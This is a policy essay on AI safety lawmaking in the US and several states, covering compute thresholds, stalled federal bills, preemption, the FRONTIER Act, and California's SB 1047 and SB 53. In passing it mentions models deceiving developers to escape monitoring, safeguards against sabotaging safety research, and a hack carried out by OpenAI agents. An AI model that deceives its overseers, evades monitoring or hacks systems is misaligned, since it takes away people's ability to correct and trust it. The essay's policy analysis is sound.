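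A law that covers 30 models is working as intended if 10^25 marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. But if the threshold was meant to pick out the few most capable models of the day, it stopped doing so within about a year. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027, so the number of models above the threshold may then grow somewhat more slowly.

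A threshold can also miss models it should catch. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, about 27 months after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with a tenth as many, and the heavier European duties would not automatically apply. For anyone concerned about catastrophe, this is more worrying than the added expense of an overly broad rule, because a dangerous model below the threshold may go unnoticed.

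### Rules designed to change

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and didn't think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. Legislators have several ways to make a law easier to correct.

A delegated power lets an official body change a law's details without a new law. The AI Act lets the European Commission alter the 10^25 threshold as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties to an especially capable model that falls below the threshold. California gave its officials less authority. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

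Delegation helps only if the agency uses its authority to update rules. Dickinson describes how American rulemaking has gathered so many procedural steps and legal risks that agencies often avoid updating rules, a condition lawyers call ossification. An agency might also use that authority to weaken a rule, for example by raising a threshold under pressure from the companies it regulates.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress attached one to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then kept renewing them until the last three lapsed in 2020. For AI, a sunset would limit the damage from an early mistake and might win over sceptics such as Dickinson. But it gives opponents a second chance to defeat the law, probably when the industry is richer and more people depend on its products. Even if a law against catastrophic risk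 had worked, its supporters would have to win again with no disaster to point to.

### Slow procedure or lack of agreement

Governments acted quickly on some AI measures, which suggests that legal procedure was not the main obstacle to binding rules. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced chips into effect within two weeks of announcing them. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT four months after its release. China's rules for generative AI took effect four months after the first draft. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eleven months after ChatGPT appeared.

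Legislatures can also act quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. California's legislature sent SB 1047 to Governor Newsom less than eight months after its introduction, and the first duties would have begun in January 2025 if he had signed it. His veto added a year, so most of California's 23 months came from disagreement over what the law should require rather than from the time it takes to pass one.

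The causes of Europe's delay are harder to separate. Legislators needed 39 months to agree on a text, and spent some of that time rewriting the draft after ChatGPT's release. The other 24 months were grace periods that they wrote into the law so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire staff. They could have chosen shorter periods without changing any procedure.

Procedure still explains part of the gap, because the fast measures all relied on powers that legislatures had granted earlier. Italy used Europe's data protection law. Biden's reporting requirement used the Defense Production Act of 1950, and the chip controls used an export law from 2018. None of these statutes gave officials a clear power to license frontier models or order a developer to stop training, so a government that wanted to do either needed a majority to pass new legislation. Executive measures are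 also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order after less than fifteen months, without needing a vote in Congress.

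## How federal AI bills stalled in the United States Congress

Between 2023 and 2025, neither chamber of Congress voted on licensing frontier models or on letting officials stop a training run. The best-known Senate vote on AI in those years was on whether states could keep making their own AI rules.

### Hearings, forums and a roadmap

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman ask for a licensing agency in May 2023. In July they heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warn that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. In September they published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and could audit them. People harmed by a model could sue its developer. The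 plan resembled Altman's, but it also covered existing models, which he had wanted to exempt. The framework contained no legal text to amend or vote on, and the senators did not turn the licensing plan into a bill before that Congress ended.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, controlled the chamber's schedule and took a different approach. From September to December 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums", which were closed to the public. More than 60 senators came to the first, where the guests included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and several labour and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, but agreeing to such a general question did not commit them to supporting any particular rule.

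In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap based on the forums. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. On catastrophic risk, they encouraged committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. That sent the question back to the committees that could have dealt with it from the start, and they now had less than eight months, interrupted by an election, before the Congress ended. Schumer had some reason to go slowly, since any bill needed Republican votes and few senators knew much about AI. Still, the forums took up the months when public alarm was fresh and Kingdon's policy window was probably most open.

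The House moved no faster than the Senate. A task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu favoured small steps, and it published its 89 recommendations in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tracked more than 150 bills about AI in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024. None became law on its own, although Congress put some AI provisions into its annual defence acts. The count overstates the failure of safety legislation, because many of the bills dealt with deepfakes, studies or the government's own use of AI. But modest safety bills also failed. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law, but neither chamber's leaders scheduled a floor vote.

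### Where a bill can stop

A bill goes first to the committee responsible for its subject, and the chair can ignore it. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. The senators had held their AI hearings in the Judiciary Committee, but this bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent that summer trying to stop states from regulating AI.

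AI also falls under many committees. A broad AI bill that Obernolte drafted in 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so he and his co-author divided most of it into 11 narrower bills. The House Science Committee approved all 11 in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

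Party leaders decide which approved bills get floor time. In the Senate, a contested bill can take most of a week, so leaders save that time for their priorities and pass minor bills by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. In December 2023, Hawley sought unanimous consent for a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. Cruz's objection ended the attempt.

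If senators object, ending debate takes 60 votes out of 100. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010, so a contested bill needs support from both. Budget bills are the main exception and can pass with a simple majority. The president can then veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end must start again.

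All bills face these obstacles, which mainly help anyone who wants nothing to happen. Leaders have little reason to spend a week of floor time on an issue that sways few voters.

### A bill that passed

As of June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of important AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

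The bill avoided each of the usual obstacles. Cruz, its lead sponsor, chaired the committee responsible for it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which took almost no floor time and made the 60-vote rule irrelevant. The House passed it 409 to 2. Melania Trump had campaigned for it, so there was no doubt the president would sign it.

The bill's subject also made it easier to pass. Teenagers told members of Congress that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, so legislators did not have to rely on a forecast of harm. Most states already punished the publication of real intimate images without consent, and Congress only had to extend a familiar crime. The bill imposed new duties on people who post the images and on websites, but not on companies that train models. Large technology companies supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that websites would delete lawful material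 to meet the deadline, but had little influence on the outcome. The bill still needed two attempts, because the House did not act on the version the Senate passed in December 2024.

A rule against catastrophic risk has almost none of these features. The victims it would protect are hypothetical, and its costs fall on a few rich companies that can afford to fight it.

### An executive order in place of a statute

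President Biden did part of what Congress had not by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations as the general threshold, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

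The order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, is a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies about their ability to meet defence needs, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine or prison. Under the order, a named class of companies had to report to a federal department or risk those penalties.

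President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that covers only the collection of information. If the Commerce Department learned that a model had done alarmingly well in a test of help with biological weapons, the order gave it no power to stop the release. Critics also argued that Congress had never meant the defence law to be used for routine supervision of commercial software, but no court decided that question. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

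A statute would have been much harder to remove in 2025, because repealing one normally takes 60 Senate votes, the same number needed to pass it. The Senate's rules had prevented a federal safety law in 2023.

### The fight over state laws

While Congress delayed, states passed their own AI laws, and from 2025 the main federal dispute was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Supporters chose a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But everything in such a bill must affect federal money, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium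 by 99 votes to 1.

That margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters knew they had lost once the compromise collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote left states free to write safety rules but didn't create any.

Republican leaders tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

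Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center raises the main objection, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and by late November 2026 the task force had not obtained a court ruling that settled the matter.

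Political pressure worked better. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models. A state House committee had approved the bill, written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, without dissent, but it died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so opposing the White House on this issue evidently did not hurt him with Republican voters.

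Companies that want one national standard argue that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow and sometimes conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the burden falls hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The group's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He also estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The burden on small businesses is also a weak argument against laws on frontier models, because hardly any small firm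 trains them.

Defenders of state laws reply that states acted because Congress didn't, and that states can test different approaches. Fiefia told the same panel that even a three-year freeze was too long, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The case for a national standard is strongest for these risks, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and a pandemic would spread beyond the state with the weakest rules.

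The two sides are closer on frontier models than it appears. They disagree about what a federal rule replacing the state rules should require of companies. The moratorium proposed in 2025 contained no safety duties, so states would have given up their own rules without getting federal safety requirements in return.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed federal safety duties for the largest developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have left state laws about how people use AI in place. But "development" covered everything a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and most precautions against catastrophe belong to that stage.

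In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

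The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a developer's duties increase with its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
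| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation |

Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend, for 90 days at a time, the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day. The bill has all four parts of a binding rule. It also comes closer to what Altman requested in 2023 than any earlier federal bill with sponsors from both parties, although only the assessors would need a licence, so a developer could start training a model without anyone's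 permission.

The standard that assessors would apply is less strict than the penalties suggest. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would probably save 10,000 lives through better medicines and has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes. Nobody can estimate either number well, and a developer would have an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

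The compute threshold is also flawed because officials could raise it but not lower it, even though better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year. Employees would have no channel for reporting violations. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised this omission, repeating a complaint that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in 2024.

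The July bill preempted less state law than the draft. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they could legislate on almost everything else. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to Capitol Releases. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office named those three laws as the preemption clause's targets.

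### After the November elections

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on the whole package in December, but the Democrats won both chambers and the terms of the deal under negotiation changed. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline with what she calls floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could enforce anything at least as protective. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan also wants assessors to work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, and the Commerce Department to order repairs if a company doesn't fix a serious weakness. Lau and colleagues add that developers would have to disclose when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

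A federal floor would answer Haworth's objection, but companies and many Republicans would lose most of what they hoped to get. Companies would still face different rules in different states, plus a federal set. Courts would also have to decide whether a state's law was more protective than the federal one, which isn't obvious if, for example, the state requires audits twice as often but exempts more companies. Obernolte, who had presented the July bill as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

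She can probably get a bill through the House in 2027, where Democrats won at least 259 of 435 seats. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, 31 Republican representatives. Trump prefers "self-policing", and in September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Jurisdiction also remains a problem, because some Democrats want a special committee on AI and several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority.

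Neither chamber had voted on the FRONTIER Act by 4 December 2026. If it does not pass before the Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the duties on large developers would begin a year after a president signed it. Even if a president signed it in mid-2027, those duties would not begin until mid-2028, more than five years after the pause letter.

The same Congress took only about three months to pass a bill on permits for energy projects and data centers, which senators had introduced in September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176 (KUNC, *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*, 2026). Trump signed it on 3 December. The law requires new data centers to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and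 Broadband Projects*, 2026). The industry accepted this requirement as part of a law that lets it build faster, and voters had just shown how much they cared about data centers.

Limits on selling advanced chips to China were also close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three such measures to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Measures attached to a bill that Congress has to pass don't need their own floor time and are awkward to veto. Safety advocates could try the same route, but it is not reliable. In 2025 the chip company Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

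Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has begun to use its existing powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which gives voluntary commitments some legal weight, because a company that publishes a safety promise and secretly ignores it may well be deceiving its customers. But a company that openly weakens its promise isn't deceiving them. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, though it can obtain an order against the practice and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

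The commission has also sided with the administration against the states. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, including one like Colorado's. If courts accepted that theory, some state rules would become unenforceable before Congress had passed anything to replace them.

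## How California rejected one AI safety law and passed a narrower one

California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic risk from frontier models, while Congress passed none. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both, so comparing them shows fairly precisely what he had to give up to get a safety bill signed into law.

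### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. These thresholds left out universities and nearly all start-ups. The cost threshold would also have narrowed the law as computing prices fell. If prices halved, a $100 million training run would cost $50 million and no longer be covered.

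Wiener's bill focused on "critical harms", which included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

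Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut down the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol, publish it with trade secrets removed, and follow it. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut that customer off.

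The legal standard was reasonable care, the same test that courts apply in negligence cases. A judge could compare a company's protocol with those of its rivals. The attorney general could sue for damages, a court order requiring changes, or a fine. Fines were available only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and they were capped at 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Since a covered model cost at least $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

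### Amendments, supporters and opponents

Wiener had already given up a good deal by then. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes his first draft as built on a "positive safety determination", which required a developer to reasonably believe that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. In August 2024, after Anthropic had asked for changes, the Assembly's appropriations committee removed a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to it. The committee also barred the attorney general from seeking large fines before any harm or imminent threat, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The new wording was an important change because it made developers answer only for their own conduct instead of vouching for the result.

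Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Hinton and Bengio, who described the bill as a minimum, supported it, as did Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic did not endorse it, but after the August amendments its chief executive wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain.

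OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it might drive engineers and companies out of California and that Congress should set the rules for frontier models. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and two former OpenAI employees publicly pointed out the contrast. No federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no binding rules for the time being.

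Meta raised a more substantial objection about open models. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded, but the duty of care did cover versions that other people had modified cheaply. Anyone with a modest budget can strip the safeguards from a published model, so Meta could have followed its protocol and still faced a lawsuit over what someone else did with its model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image dataset helped start the boom in modern AI, argued similarly in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and deprive university researchers of open models to study. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in her start-up, but her argument does not depend on that.

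Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House who represented San Francisco, cited Li when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Several other Democrats in California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto it, which made doing so easier to defend within his own party.

The legislature still passed the bill, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the article on the bill in Kris Yotam's wiki. The Senate's vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was six short of the required 54. In any case, the legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

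### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

By itself, the danger of small models is a reason to regulate them too. Newsom's argument would be stronger if a model's size were unrelated to its danger, because the law would then burden developers of large models without reducing the risk. In 2024, however, size was a rough but useful guide to danger. General-purpose models had become better at biology and hacking as developers spent more on training them. The clearest exceptions were models trained on biological data, which can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Biden's executive order had set a much lower threshold for those models, and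 California could have copied it.

Large models also tend to gain an ability first, and better methods later make it possible in smaller ones. Tests of the largest models would therefore have shown officials what smaller ones would soon be able to do.

Newsom did not treat the danger of small models as a sufficient reason for a veto, since he later signed SB 53. That law has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it omits more developers than SB 1047 did. Its preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks "in the future" and that California may then need another law.

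His other complaint about the bill's scope was that it ignored where people use a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The bill did apply to covered models however they were used, but the duties concerned mass casualties and very large damage. A developer would have tested a model once for those dangers, and a customer could then have used it to summarise emails without doing anything further.

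Newsom had a stronger argument when he asked for evidence. He wrote that the state should not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and in September 2024 there was little public evidence that these systems had catastrophic abilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that he should demand it. Yet in the same message Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also opened by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and it is reasonable to suspect that this influenced him too.

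### The report Newsom commissioned

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics what a better law would contain. Li was one of the group's three leaders, and TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* describes her as a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

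*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June, was less favourable to the veto than the choice of the group's leaders had suggested. The group took no position on any bill, but rejected the idea that policy must wait until somebody has been harmed. They noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They thought evidence of danger had grown in the three months since their draft. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks.

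The companies themselves had chosen to publish nearly all of this new evidence, so Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on rules that would produce information, under the motto "trust but verify". To show why verification was needed, they cited the tobacco and oil industries, which had research on the harm their products did and misrepresented it while governments were deciding what to do. They wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, outsiders to be able to test models without fear of being sued, and whistleblowers to have protection.

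They also proposed that developers report accidents to the government, as airlines and drug companies do. They advised starting with a short list of reportable events, because trivial reports had overwhelmed regulators in other fields, and extending it as officials learned more. They partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They wanted regulators to consider a model's risk evaluation results and how widely people use it, as well as its size (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

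### What SB 53 kept

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it contained little besides whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added safety duties in July, three weeks after the report came out. A July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes a bill that protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. That version also required outside audits from 2030. He had dropped all three provisions by September, when the committee noted that the bill had changed to address opponents' concerns.

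Anthropic endorsed this bill outright. The Senate passed it by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and the Assembly passed it with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate margin was almost identical to that for SB 1047. Wiener's cuts to the earlier bill brought in eleven more Assembly votes, but SB 1047 had passed without them in 2024. Newsom had then vetoed it, and most of the cuts were needed to get his signature.

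The table compares the two final texts. The details of SB 53 come from the signed version in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk; be able to shut it down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
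| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm; attorney general can seek fines |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone is harmed |

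The main provision of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is the duty of care, which would have let a court find a company's precautions inadequate. Under SB 53, a court can find only that a company didn't take the precautions it had announced, or misled people about them.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it then does, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company sets its own danger levels and decides which safeguards are enough. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A commitment to pause is therefore enforceable under the law only while the company keeps it in the framework.

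Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't see these reports or summaries, but the office will publish anonymous totals once a year from January 2027.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow, as the experts had advised. Loss of control over a model, or theft of one, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

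Within seven months, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a hack that OpenAI probably did not have to report under SB 53's definition, because it injured nobody. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points to this gap. SB 1047 would probably have covered the hack, because its definition included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, whenever either demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

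SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one way. It lets the attorney general fine a company for a missing document or a false statement even if no one has been harmed, whereas SB 1047 reserved its large fines for violations that had already hurt someone or were about to.

### New York and Colorado

New York's governor also narrowed an AI safety bill, but she did so when signing it rather than by vetoing it. As introduced in early 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, required annual outside audits, a provision that Bommasani and colleagues mention in their report. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill that June. The version they passed still resembled SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

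New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Under the agreed amendments, New York adopted most of SB 53's text, including the $500 million revenue test, and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a small oversight office in its financial regulator, neither of which California has. The law's requirements begin in January 2027.

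Hochul's changes made New York's law nearly the same as California's SB 53, which weakens the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. They also meant that no state law on frontier models in 2025 went much further than SB 53.

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 regulated how people use AI, as Newsom argued laws should. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required developers and users to take care to prevent discrimination. It did not address catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and legislators tried and failed to amend it the following spring. They then postponed its start from February to June 2026.

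Colorado's act never took effect. Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, but it drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The original act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time.

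A law on how AI is used proved no easier to sustain than a law on AI models, and may be harder. SB 53 burdens a handful of rich companies, while Colorado's act would have applied to employers, banks, insurers and hospitals across the state. A long delay gave them time to object.

### Enforcing SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law's requirements took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

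OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods and relied on substitute tests.

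The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI drafted the requirement, interpreted it when it became inconvenient, and used its own tests to judge whether the model met it. A court could overrule OpenAI's interpretation, but only if the attorney general sued, because only he can seek a fine under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

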